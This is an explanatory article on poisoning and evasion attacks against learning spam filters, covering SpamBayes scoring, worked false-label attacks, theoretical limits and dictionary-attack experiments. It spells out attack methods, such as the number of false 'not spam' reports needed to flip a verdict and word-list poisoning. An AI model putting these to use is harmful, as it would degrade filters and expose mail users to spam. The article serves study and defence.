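# Data poisoning of spam filters that keep learning, and the disguised spam that evades them

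## How a spam filter learns, and the two ways to attack it

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, and a spam filter is a program that separates it from legitimate mail, called ham. Many filters learn from messages labeled "spam" or "ham", counting or weighing the words in them to estimate which label a new message should get. Email costs so little to send that spam can be profitable even if hardly anyone responds. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) puts the response rate needed at perhaps one recipient in ten thousand or fewer. A spammer whose messages stop getting through therefore has good reason to reword them and try again.

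One old way of rewording spam is leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, as in "m0rtg@ge". People can still read the word, but a filter trained only on "mortgage" has no record of the new spelling. After enough people report such messages, the filter learns that spelling too, and the spammer can switch to another. The source and content of a determined campaign can change hourly, according to *The War Against Spam*, a short account of Google's mail filtering by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen from about 2007. Ham also changes, because people's interests change. For both reasons, the FAQ of SpamBayes (2009), a free filter targeted in several of the best-known attack studies, advises users to train it on recent mail.

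A spam filter has to keep learning, but spammers write a large part of what it learns from. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tries to change what the filter learns by controlling some of its training messages or their labels. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the filter as it is and changes the message until it gets through. How well either attack works depends on the calculations the filter uses.

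### One message through the filter

In the typical setup Cormack describes, the filter handles incoming messages one at a time. It breaks each message into tokens (units of text, usually words), computes a score from them and compares the score with a threshold. Ham goes to the inbox, and spam goes to a quarantine folder, which the user opens irregularly or never. A user who notices an error in either place may report it, and the filter then updates its memory.

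A spam filter makes two kinds of errors. A false positive is ham that it treats as spam, and a false negative is spam that it treats as ham. Users see false negatives whenever they open the inbox. False positives go to a folder that many users hardly ever check, as Taylor and colleagues note, so the filter gets far fewer corrections for them.

The splitting step involves choices that differ between filters. SpamBayes cuts the text at white space, skips words of fewer than three characters and replaces any word of more than twelve with a token that records only its first letter and its length. The filter in Goodman and Yih's *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training* (2006) instead treats a run of letters and digits as one token and a run of other symbols as another. It would cut "m0rtg@ge" into "m0rtg", "@" and "ge", where SpamBayes would keep it whole. It also keeps header tokens separate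 from body tokens, and counts "John" in the subject line and "John" in the address line as different tokens.

### How SpamBayes computes a score

SpamBayes grew out of Graham's 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*, which reported that a filter that just combined the spam probabilities of individual words missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. The following year, Robinson's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* reworked the arithmetic, and the SpamBayes programmers adopted the new version. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same algorithm. The formulas below follow the notation of *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, which made SpamBayes a standard target.

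Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training mail, and let N_S(w) and N_H(w) be the numbers of those that contain the token w. The raw score of the token is

P(w) = (N_S(w) / N_S) / (N_S(w) / N_S + N_H(w) / N_H)

This is the share of spam containing w, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham containing w. Robinson chose shares over counts so that a filter doesn't lean towards "spam" just because, say, 90 percent of a person's mail is spam.

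Rare tokens need a correction. A token that has turned up in one spam message and no ham gets a raw score of exactly 1, which is absurd on the strength of one message. It is also dangerous. Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, pointed out that a single 0 or 1 among the token scores would settle the verdict on the whole message regardless of the rest. Robinson's remedy is to mix the raw score with a prior guess:

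f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, x is the score assumed for a token with no history, and s is the weight of that assumption, expressed as a number of messages. Robinson suggested x = 0.5 and s = 1 as starting values. According to Peters, SpamBayes set s at 0.45.

Suppose a filter has trained on 200 spam and 100 ham messages, and the word "minutes" (as in the minutes of a meeting) appears in 2 of the spam and 9 of the ham. Then P = (2 / 200) / (2 / 200 + 9 / 100) = 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10. With Robinson's starting values, f = (1 × 0.5 + 11 × 0.10) / (1 + 11) = 1.6 / 12, or about 0.13. The correction moves the score only slightly towards 0.5, so the word is still good evidence of ham. A word that was not in the training messages scores 0.5.

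Even with smoothing, one labelled message can greatly change a word's score when its class is scarce in the training mail. Peters gave the example of a filter trained on 30,000 ham and only 100 spam messages, where "fudge" had appeared in 100 of the ham and none of the spam. The word's smoothed score was 0.002, but it would have been 0.75 if one of the spam messages had contained it. Peters was discussing a technical option for unbalanced mailboxes, not an attack.

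SpamBayes scores a message using at most 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any token that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Most testers had found that ignoring this middle band improved accuracy. Security was another reason. Peters (2003) noted in *Back to language issue (long)* that unknown words score 0.5 and that counting them would leave a hole for spammers to exploit. Because the filter ignores these words, adding gibberish to a message doesn't change its score, though it does enlarge the database.

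The filter then combines the remaining n scores by a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent significance tests:

H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 · Σ ln f(w))

The sum runs over the n tokens, and χ²₂ₙ stands for the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. In words, H is the chance that n independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a product as small as the one the filter found. Many hammy tokens make the product tiny, so H near 0 signals ham, which takes some getting used to. A second quantity, S, comes from the same formula with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), and S near 0 signals spam. The final score is

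I = (1 + H − S) / 2

and runs from 0 for ham to 1 for spam. Nelson and colleagues give the cutoffs as 0.15 and 0.9: up to 0.15 the message is ham, above 0.9 it is spam, and anything between is "unsure". (The project's FAQ gives 0.20 for the lower default, as does Meyer, in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*, so experiments with "default settings" may not all use the same ones.) The lopsided range is deliberate, since most people would rather see some spam than lose a real message.

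A very short message might have only two tokens that count, "minutes" at 0.13 and "agenda" at 0.20. With two tokens, the formula for H reduces to p(1 − ln p), where p is the product of the scores. That gives H of about 0.12, S of about 0.95 and a final score of about 0.09, which is ham. If the two scores were 0.1 and 0.9 instead, H and S would be equal and the message would score exactly 0.5. Robinson considered this a virtue. When someone forwards a spam message to a friend during a conversation about spam, there is evidence for both spam and ham, yet many rival methods would have classified the message with confidence.

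Robinson also acknowledged that the calculation falsely assumes the words in an email are independent of one another, and that its result is an indicator rather than a true probability. The case for using it was that it worked better in testing than the alternatives.

The unsure category makes experiments harder to interpret. Meyer reports that it typically receives between one and five percent of a user's mail. Nelson and colleagues consider ham marked unsure nearly as bad as ham sent to the spam folder, because a filter that marks everything unsure saves its user no time.

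### Filters that add up weights

The other common design is the linear classifier, and the version in Goodman and Yih is one of the simplest learning filters. Every token has a weight, which starts at zero. The filter adds up the weights of the tokens in a message and converts the sum z into a probability of spam, p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ), where e is the base of natural logarithms. If p exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.9, the filter classifies the message as spam.

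When the filter receives the true label, it updates the weight of every token in the message. It adds (1 − p) × 0.02 to each weight if the message was spam and subtracts p × 0.02 if it was ham. The factor 0.02 is the learning rate, which keeps each step small. A new filter gives every message p = 0.5, so its first spam message adds 0.01 to the weight of each token it contains. A later spam message that scores 0.99 adds only 0.0002.

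The method was simple but did well. On a public collection from the 2005 spam track of TREC, a series of evaluations for text-retrieval software, it missed 1.72 percent of spam when the threshold allowed 0.1 percent of ham to be misclassified as spam. The best competition entry at that setting missed 1.78 percent. Goodman and Yih had tuned their filter on that collection after the competition, but they placed near the top on a private collection they had never seen. Other designs were also in use by then. *Relaxed Online SVMs*, a paper from a later TREC, mentions compression-based filters, ensembles of several methods and support vector machines.

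The same training message from an attacker affects the two designs differently. SpamBayes counts messages, so blatant spam shifts the counts of its tokens as much as borderline spam does. The linear filter changes more when its error on a message is larger, so spam that it already classifies correctly barely changes it.

Both designs use a decision boundary, which separates the scores the filter treats as spam from those it treats as ham. An attacker can shift this boundary by poisoning the training data, or evade the filter by disguising a spam message so that it scores as ham.

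Large services do not rely on one such score alone to classify mail. In the system that Taylor and colleagues describe, Google combined hand-written rules, rules inferred by a learning algorithm, clustering, and a running estimate of each sender's reputation. The reputation score was based on how much spam and ham had come from a network address or domain, and mail from sources with a very low reputation went straight to the spam folder whatever its wording. Much of the research tests a single text classifier in isolation. An attack that ruins such a classifier might do less damage to a system with several layers, but experiments on SpamBayes can't show how much less.

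### Where the labels come from, and when the filter uses them

Everything a filter learns depends on labels, and someone or something has to supply them.

Users are the obvious source of labelled examples. Webmail services put buttons such as "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" next to each message, and every click labels an example, including clicks from accounts that an attacker controls. Many honest users never click, and those who do mark only the mistakes, so the service has to guess the labels of everything else. Taylor and colleagues describe the risk when a new kind of spam appears and fewer than half of its recipients report it. The unreported copies look like mail that nobody minded, so a careless choice of training examples would teach the filter that most of the new spam is ham. Google used rules of thumb to limit the damage.

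A filter can also learn from its own verdicts. Google's reputation statistics counted automatic classifications alongside user clicks. SpamBayes does this in a milder form. Its training page lists recent messages with the spam or ham box already ticked to match the filter's guess, and the user corrects any mistakes. A user in a hurry may confirm the guesses without checking them. In both systems, the filter can end up training on its own errors as if they were correct.

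A filter can also learn from corrections alone. The SpamBayes project recommends that after a short initial period users train only on false positives, false negatives and unsure messages. Meyer writes that earlier tests had found this better than training on everything. In his own entries in the 2005 TREC evaluation, however, the variant that trained on everything scored 0.172 on a measure of error across all thresholds, where lower is better, and the one that trained on errors scored 0.209. The second variant also counted pairs of words, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone.

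None of these arrangements keeps an attacker's mail out of training, as Nelson and colleagues explain. A filter that retrains on all mail will include whatever the attacker sends. The attack still works if a person labels the training mail by hand, because it only needs its messages to be correctly labeled as spam. Training only on errors may not help either, since an attacker may be able to write messages that do the intended harm and also fool the current filter. In their experiments, they let the attacker write the body of each message but not its headers, and assumed that every attack message was labeled spam.

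The timing of updates also matters. In online learning, the filter updates after each message or report, as the linear filter above does. In periodic retraining, it collects labelled mail and updates in batches, for example weekly. The TREC evaluations used an idealised form of online learning, which Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) calls "immediate feedback". The filter classifies each message and receives the true label before moving on to the next. Real users label mail more slowly and less reliably, and in 2006 the organisers added a test with delayed labels.

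Many studies described as "online" retrain in batches. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) present *Adversarial Machine Learning* as a treatment of attacks on online machine learning, but the systems they describe retrain periodically, and they specify in a footnote that their formal model is batch training. The word itself may cause part of the confusion. Cormack uses "on-line" for a filter that classifies messages one by one as they arrive, but such a filter may still update its memory only occasionally.

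With weekly retraining, a poisoned message has no effect until the next update, so the operator has time to inspect the batch, but a disguise that gets past the filter may keep working all week. With online learning, a disguise can stop working after a few reports, but a false label takes effect just as quickly.

### Poisoning, evasion and the classification of attacks

The two-word message from earlier shows how poisoning works on a small scale. The filter had trained on 200 spam and 100 ham messages, and "minutes" scored 0.13. An attacker then sends 20 spam messages containing the word, and the filter trains on them, correctly labeled as spam. The word has now appeared in 22 of 220 spam messages and 9 of 100 ham. Its raw and smoothed scores both rise to 0.53, inside the band that SpamBayes ignores, so only "agenda" still counts toward the message's score. That score rises from 0.09 to just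 under 0.20, which moves a harmless note about a meeting from ham to unsure. A dictionary attack raises the scores of tens of thousands of words at once in the same way.

Evasion leaves all those counts unchanged. The spammer might give a telltale word a spelling for which the filter has no counts, so that it scores 0.5 and is left out of the total, or might add words typical of ham to lower the total.

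*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the classification that most later work uses. It sorts attacks into eight classes using three independent distinctions. An attack is "causative" if the attacker influences training and "exploratory" otherwise. It violates integrity if it aims to produce false negatives, or availability if it aims to produce false positives. It is either targeted at a particular message or indiscriminate across a broad class of them. Huang and colleagues later added another kind of violation, in which the attacker extracts private information from the filter. The table gives an example, adapted from Barreno and colleagues, for each combination of the first two distinctions.

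| | Spam gets through (false negatives) | Ham gets lost (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker influences training | Harmless messages use the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept them | Spam carries the words of legitimate mail, so that the filter learns to block them |
| Attacker leaves training alone | The spammer disguises or rewords the message | The spammer forges the victim's address as sender, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

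The top row of the table covers poisoning, and the lower left cell covers evasion. The attack in the lower right cell floods a mailbox without misleading the filter, so it is neither.

The top left cell is perhaps the least intuitive. Barreno and colleagues illustrate it with the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", which an attacker could rearrange as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that only registers which words are present. If the filter trains on the second as ham, it becomes less likely to catch the first. The attacker has to make sure the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and words that have often appeared in past spam would be harder to make look legitimate.

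The third question separates attacks that otherwise work in the same way. A dictionary attack is indiscriminate and is meant to make the filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off. A focused attack targets one expected message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends spam full of the names of rival companies, their products and their employees, so that the rivals' bids never reach the customer. Barreno and colleagues note that the answers to this question lie on a spectrum. A spammer who will settle for any of fifty variants of a text is doing much the same thing as one with a single fixed text, but has fifty chances to succeed.

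The two rows can also overlap once a filter keeps learning. A spam message padded with innocent words is evasion when it arrives. If the recipient reports it and the filter trains on it, those words pick up some spam score, so the message has slightly poisoned the filter, whether or not its sender intended that.

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that spammers' known attacks on filters in use were mostly evasive, either disguising spam words or adding innocent text. They studied poisoning because only systems that learn are vulnerable to it and because they thought it could do more harm. Their evidence that poisoning works came from experiments on stored mail.

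## What theory says about moving a filter with false labels

Most of the theory on poisoning concerns linear filters, which add up token weights, because their updates can be written as a short formula. A small example shows how quickly an attacker who controls some of the labels can move the decision boundary in a chosen direction.

### Seventeen false labels

For example, a filter updates after every message, with a learning rate of 0.1. A spam message contains two tokens in the filter's vocabulary, with weights of 1.5 and 1.0. Its score is 2.5, which the filter converts into a spam probability of 0.92. An attacker's account then reports the message as "not spam". The filter treats the report as a ham label and lowers both weights by 0.1 times the predicted probability, or about 0.092. The same message would now score 2.32.

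The attacker keeps sending the message and reporting it as ham:

| False "ham" labels so far | Score | Predicted probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 17 | −0.02 | 0.49 |

After 17 false labels the score is below zero, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 delivers the message. The steps shrink from 0.18 to 0.10 as the predicted probability falls. The weights finish at 0.24 and −0.26. The second token now counts as weak evidence of ham, which helps any other spam that contains it get past the filter.

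The number of false labels the attack takes depends heavily on the filter's settings. With Goodman and Yih's learning rate of 0.02, it would take 86 false labels. A filter that protects ham by calling a message spam only when its spam probability is above 0.9 would let this message through after two.

Honest users counter false labels by reporting the message as spam. Each report raises both weights by 0.1 times (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of spam. A false label moves the score twelve times as far as an honest one when the score is 2.5, but about equally far near the boundary. After the 17th false label, one honest report lifts the score back to 0.08, but it would take 68 to restore it to 2.5.

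If both kinds of label keep arriving, the score hovers where their pushes balance. With a share q of false labels, that happens when q · p = (1 − q) · (1 − p), which gives p = 1 − q. If one label in ten is false, the probability p stays near 0.9, and the attacker needs more than half of the labels to keep it below 0.5. The balance depends on the attacker's share of the labels, not of the mail or the users. If 1,000 people receive the message and 30 report it, while 100 of the attacker's accounts vote "not spam", the attacker supplies 77 percent of the labels.

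### Choosing which examples to corrupt, and when

An attacker might do better than repeat one message. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied attackers who pick the best examples to corrupt and the best moments to do it. Their learner is a logistic classifier like the one above, with an added penalty on large weights, trained on a stream of T examples. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, any defence, and the entire stream in advance, and may alter up to K examples.

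They consider two goals. In the semi-online setting only the final model counts, as when a company trains a classifier on a stream and puts it to use afterwards. In the fully online setting the model is at work throughout, so damage at every step counts. A mail filter that keeps learning is closer to the fully online case. Let w_t be the weights after t examples and f(w) the harm done by a model with weights w, such as its error rate. The attacker then maximises

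f(w_T) in the semi-online setting, or

f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T) in the fully online setting,

while changing no more than K examples. Each set of weights has to follow from the one before by the learner's own update rule.

This problem is awkward to solve. An error rate moves in jumps, so Wang and Chaudhuri replaced it with a smooth substitute. Altering one example affects all the weights that come after it, so they used the chain rule to trace the effect forward through the stream. Trying every possible choice of K positions would take far too long, and they tested three shortcuts:

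- The Incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example has the most influence on the goal at that point.
- The Interval attack alters an unbroken run of K examples and searches for the best place to put it.
- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack spends part of its budget on the first examples in the stream and spreads the rest evenly over what follows.

The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four data sets, including Spambase, a public set of email features. Every learner started from a classifier trained on clean data and was more than 90 percent accurate when not attacked. The Incremental and Interval attacks did the most damage overall in the semi-online setting, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most in the fully online one. Two simpler attacks, one that ignored the order of the stream and one that only flipped labels, did less harm than the best of these. Label flipping is the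 closest match to a false "not spam" report, so the results for the stronger attacks probably overstate what an attacker can do with the report button alone.

The timing of attacks on the final model depended on the learning rate. They concentrated on the end of the stream when the rate was constant or fell slowly, and on the beginning when it fell fast. Learners with a fast-falling rate were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri guessed that such a model depends too much on a few early examples. They suggested using the average of the weights over the second half of the steps so far, but did not test this.

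In their method, the learner makes the same update for an example with features x and label y as for one with features −x and the opposite label, so they changed only the features and not the labels. This shortcut doesn't work for email, because a message can't contain a word a negative number of times.

### Attackers who cannot see the future

No spammer knows next week's mail. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who sees each training example only as it arrives and decides on the spot how to alter it. This attacker knows the update rule and the current weights, but neither the coming examples nor the distribution that produces them. They treat the attacker as a controller in the engineering sense, like the software that keeps a chemical plant at a set temperature. At each step the attacker pays a cost

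g = λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's target) + (how large the alteration is)

and tries to keep the running total low. The factor λ sets how much the target matters relative to the effort, and later costs count for slightly less than earlier ones.

In the main method, the attacker guesses future examples by sampling from those already seen, plans the best alterations for a number of steps ahead, makes only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives. In a second version, the attacker learns a policy beforehand by reinforcement learning, using trial and error in simulation.

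They first tried this on a toy problem in which the learner estimates the centres of two clusters and the attacker tries to drive the estimates apart. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy attacker who considered only the current step. Planning ahead reduced it to 1,265, and the learned policy reduced it to 1,267. An attacker who knew all the future data reached 1,256, less than one percent below the planner's total.

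Zhang and colleagues then tested the attackers on ten real data sets, none of them email, using a logistic classifier for five. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven data sets where it had time to look 80 steps ahead, while the greedy attacker did barely better than doing nothing. The successful attackers made large changes early and smaller ones later to hold the model in place.

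There is also a proof that the attacker's disadvantage shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples observed. The guarantee is loose because, with the experiments' discount factor of 0.99 per step, the bound is informative only if the attacker's estimate of the distribution is within about 0.01 of the truth, on a scale that runs to 2. The experiments are better evidence, but their attacker intercepts and rewrites other people's examples, whereas a spammer can usually only add new ones.

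### Attack strength and long-run error

Neither of these studies gives a formula for where the model ends up. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, derived one for attacks on labels alone. In their set-up a "teacher" supplies correct labels, the attacker shifts them towards a target of its own, and a "student" learns from the result. The student's distance d from the teacher is 0 when it reproduces the correct labels and 1 when it reproduces the attacker's. Shifting labels costs the attacker an amount governed by a number C, so a low C means a strong attack. For a linear student that trains on very large batches, the long-run distance under the best possible attack is

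d = 1 / (C + 1)

The distance therefore changes smoothly with the strength of the attack, but accuracy drops suddenly. Suppose the attacker wants to reverse every verdict. While d is below one half, the student's scores are too small but have the right sign, so all its verdicts are correct. Once d passes one half, every sign flips. In this idealised case, accuracy drops from 100 percent to zero at C = 1. In experiments on image classification with several kinds of neural network, accuracy collapsed in a similar way, though less abruptly with small batches.

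Batch size also affects how far the attacker gets if the attacker applies the same shift to all labels in a batch. When C is 1, the formula for greedy attacks gives a distance of 0.75 for a student that learns from one example at a time, 0.55 for batches of ten, and 0.5 for very large batches. If the attacker can choose a different shift for each example, the distance is 0.75 at any batch size, and periodic retraining loses its apparent advantage.

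Greedy attacks were nearly as good as all-knowing ones here. This need not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the two greedy attackers are different. The one in the 2019 experiments optimised only for the current step. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker looked one step ahead and gave that step a heavy weight, tuned in advance on past data. This gave it most of the benefit of planning further ahead.

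The analysis also covers an attacker who reaches only a share ρ of each batch. In large batches, this has the same effect as multiplying the attacker's costs by 1/ρ. With C = 1, d is 0.09 if the attacker reaches a tenth of the examples, compared with 0.5 if the attacker reaches all of them. The labels in this model are numbers, so the attacker can push one beyond its target value, which is impossible with a button that has two settings. If labels cannot go past the target, d stays at or below ρ under the same equations, so an attacker with a minority of the labels never gets past halfway. This agrees with the balance point in the two-token example.

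### Defences that discard suspicious examples

All of these students and learners accept nearly anything the attacker sends. A filter could instead refuse to train on examples that look wrong. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) analysed four rules for refusing examples in an online logistic classifier. They assumed the attacker adds examples to the stream to move the classifier to a particular target model.

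In theory, the outcomes fall into regimes. In the easy regime, a simple attack that always pushes the filter straight towards the attacker's target gets there quickly, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In the hard regime, no attack reaches the target, however many examples the attacker adds. In the cases between these, an attack may work but needs more skill or more examples.

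| Rule for accepting a training example | Regime |
|---|---|
| Its features are not too large overall | Always easy |
| Someone other than the attacker labels it | Easy or hard, depending on the labelling rule and the target |
| It lies close to the average example with the same label | Easy if the limit is loose, hard if it is tight enough and the target lies in the wrong direction |
| "Slab": it lies close to that average when measured along the line between the spam and ham averages | As above, but hard for a wider range of limits |

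The second row matters for spam because the messages in a dictionary attack really are spam. Labeling messages correctly stops some attacks completely but leaves others as easy as before.

The Slab rule did best in tests on four data sets of medical records, film reviews and images. It could stay in the hard regime while accepting 70 to 80 percent of the clean examples. It would probably also block the 17-label attack, since blatant spam with a ham label lies far from the ham average along the line that the rule measures. But it would reject some honest corrections too, because a legitimate message that the filter mistook for spam may look a lot like spam. Those corrections are the most useful examples for training the filter. The rule also requires an initial set of clean mail that the attacker could not have tampered with.

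Reaching a target model once is not the same as causing errors all the time. For the fully online setting, Wang and colleagues weakened the attacker of 2018, who now knows only past examples and can add new ones only at set positions. They proved two results for an attacker who adds one example for every ten clean ones:

- If the data have a single feature whose sign gives the label, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10 percent of the clean examples.
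- If there are 10,000 features and each clean example involves only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

Each clean example corrects the whole model in the one-feature case, but only one of 10,000 weights in the second case, where a poisoned example can change them all. Mail is probably closer to the second case because it has many thousands of tokens and a typical message uses few of them, although real messages do contain more than one word. The experiments fit this reading. Error rates were highest for the film reviews, which have 100 features and classes that are hard to tell apart, and lowest for the nine-feature medical records.

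### How much corruption any learner can tolerate

There is a limit to how much a better defence can help. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved that if an attacker controls at least ε / (1 + ε) of the examples, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, regardless of its computing power or the amount of data.

The proof compares two imaginary worlds. In world A, lottery newsletters are ham and pharmacy newsletters are spam. In world B, these labels are reversed. In each world the newsletters make up a share ε of their class, and all other mail is the same in both. The attacker in world A replaces a share β of the ham examples with pharmacy newsletters. Lottery newsletters then make up a share (1 − β) · ε of the ham examples, and pharmacy newsletters a share β. In world B the attacker inserts lottery newsletters instead, which swaps the two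 shares. If β = (1 − β) · ε, the shares are equal, so the ham examples look the same in both worlds. The attacker does the same with the spam examples, which leaves the filter no way to tell the worlds apart. If it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies a share ε of each class. Solving for β gives the limit, β = ε/(1 + ε).

For an error of 10 percent, the limit is about 9.1 percent of the training examples. For a false positive rate of one in 1,000, which is not especially strict for a mail filter, it is one example in 1,001. These limits are for a guarantee that has to hold for every possible mix of mail, so a filter may do much better on the mail it actually gets. Random mistakes by careless users are also far less harmful than malicious ones by a few determined users. Kearns and Li point out that for some kinds of rule, a learner can cope with random label errors at any rate below one half.

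The attacker in this proof corrupts a random share of the examples and can't choose which. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked whether being able to choose would help the attacker. It makes almost no difference against efficient algorithms that must work on any distribution. For a single known distribution, it can make a very large difference under a standard cryptographic assumption, though the problems used to prove this were specially built. The gap is at most a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, so that a spam label and a ham label on the same message cancel out. The two-token filter is not one of these, because a false ham label followed by an honest spam label changes its score from 2.5 to 2.33.

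### Recent theory on models that never stop training

Kearns and Li's learner trains and then stops. Work from 2025 and 2026 deals with models that go on learning while the attack continues.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes an upper limit on the long-run damage from an attacker who watches the model and adapts. It assumes that each new example has a fixed probability of being poisoned, as when a small share of users sends bad feedback, and that poisoned examples stay within a permitted range. The operator can then choose settings, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights, that lower this limit but sacrifice some ordinary accuracy. So far the method covers linear classifiers and estimating an average.

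*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) uses a model closer to periodic retraining. Data arrive in successive tasks, which for a mail filter could be weekly batches, and a penalty keeps each new model close to the last. Hu and Duan show that the model can recover from a fixed number of poisoned batches, however badly the attacker corrupts them, if the operator checks each update against the one before and rejects suspicious batches. It can also cope with frequent poisoning if the poison adds only limited noise with no consistent direction. But if the attacker poisons a constant share of the batches and always pushes the same way, no method of this kind can guarantee that the model converges on the right answer, because the poison looks like a real change in the data. A months-long campaign of false "not spam" reports is an attack of this sort.

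A filter is easier to protect when all the labels are correct. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) let the attacker inject any number of examples into the stream, provided that each has its true label. The learner may decline to answer, much as SpamBayes can mark a message "unsure", and is penalised for this only on genuine examples. If the attacker fixes the injections in advance, the learner can keep both its mistakes and its needless abstentions to around √(d · T) over T messages, where d measures how complex its rules can be. In general, no learner can do better on both counts. This guarantee holds whatever share of the mail is injected, whereas there is a limit on the share of corrupted examples a learner can tolerate. But the bound can be large, because d is roughly the number of tokens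 for a linear filter. With 10,000 tokens and a million messages, it allows 100,000 mistakes and as many needless abstentions, ignoring constant factors. The result also assumes that some rule available to the learner labels every message correctly, and people do not always agree on what is spam.

### How these assumptions fit real mail

Nearly all of these attackers know the filter's weights and update rule. Wang and Chaudhuri defend this assumption by arguing that attackers can often reconstruct a system's settings, and that secrecy is a poor defence anyway. A spammer can open accounts with a mail service and see which folder a test message lands in, but that reveals only the verdict, not the weights. In a service like Google's, the verdict might also be due to the sender's reputation rather than the wording. Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learner worked without the update rule, but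 it still had access to the current weights at every step and 1,000 earlier examples to practise on. Lacking such knowledge therefore weakens the clever attacks more than the crude one, because repeating a message and clicking "not spam" requires no knowledge of the filter.

An attacker can realistically control labels in a shared webmail filter but not in a personal one, so the attacks measured on SpamBayes work through message content alone. The theory counts every label equally, whereas a webmail service can limit how much each user contributes. But the attacker can send the message only to accounts it controls, so that no honest recipient sees it. Any honest labels that offset the false ones must then come from other messages with the same tokens. There will be plenty of these for common words, but there may be none for a newly invented spelling, and 17 votes could then be a large majority.

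The assumption of steady traffic fails most clearly. Most of these results, including those of Zhang, Margiotta and their colleagues, take clean examples from a distribution that never changes, but a spam campaign can change its wording within hours. An attacker who plans from past mail is then planning for messages that no longer arrive, and a defender's averages from clean examples go out of date. Changing traffic does not reliably remove the effects of poisoning either. Without a penalty on large weights, a linear filter adjusts a token's weight only when the token appears in a labelled message, so a false weight on a rare word can last until an honest user labels mail that contains it.

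## Experiments that poison a filter through its training mail

Researchers measure poisoning in the laboratory by training two copies of a filter on the same stored collection of labelled mail, with attack messages added for one copy. They then compare how the two copies classify fresh mail, which gives a fairly precise measure of the damage. But because the researchers add the attack messages themselves, the experiment can't show how easily an outsider could get them into the training mail, or whether any spammer would find it worth the effort.

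### A dictionary sent as spam

The standard example is the attack on SpamBayes by Nelson and colleagues. They drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection made for the 2005 TREC evaluation. The collection contains 52,790 spam and 39,399 ham messages and is based on email from the energy company Enron. The researchers split each inbox into ten parts, trained the filter on nine of them plus the attack messages, which were all labeled as spam, and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this until they had tested the filter on every part.

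Their choice of words for the attack depends on two properties of SpamBayes. A word's score depends only on that word's own counts, so adding other words to an attack message doesn't weaken its effect on the words already there. And when a word's score goes up, the score of any message containing it rises or stays the same. An attacker therefore loses nothing by adding words, and the ideal attack message would contain every word. If the attacker is targeting a particular message and knows what it will say, the words of that message are enough.

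Nelson and colleagues simulated an attack that sends every possible word, which is impossible in practice, and compared it with attacks using two word lists that an attacker could download. One was the dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell, with 98,568 words. The other was the 90,000 most common words in a collection of postings to Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

With 101 of the Usenet messages in the training mail, about one percent of the total, SpamBayes misclassified 36 percent of ham. The Aspell dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. The simulated attack with every word soon made the filter classify all ham as spam. The filter's classification of spam hardly changed. Nelson and colleagues judged that with attack messages at one percent of the training mail, most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter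 on.

The result seems fairly robust. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a doctoral thesis by a member of the same group, reports the same 36 percent when the attack messages had headers copied from real spam instead of empty ones. Shrinking the inbox to 2,000 messages or raising the share of spam to 75 or 90 percent made little difference.

Measured in tokens, however, the attack made up far more than one percent of the training mail. An attack message of 90,000 words is as long as a novel. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that with 204 attack messages, or two percent of the mail, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original messages together, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. Those figures imply that an ordinary message had slightly under 300 tokens and that an attack message was over 300 times as long. At the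 one percent level, the attacker therefore supplied about three quarters of all the tokens. Nelson and colleagues argue that the number of messages is more visible than their length. That may be true for a person looking through a mailbox, but a program can easily check message length.

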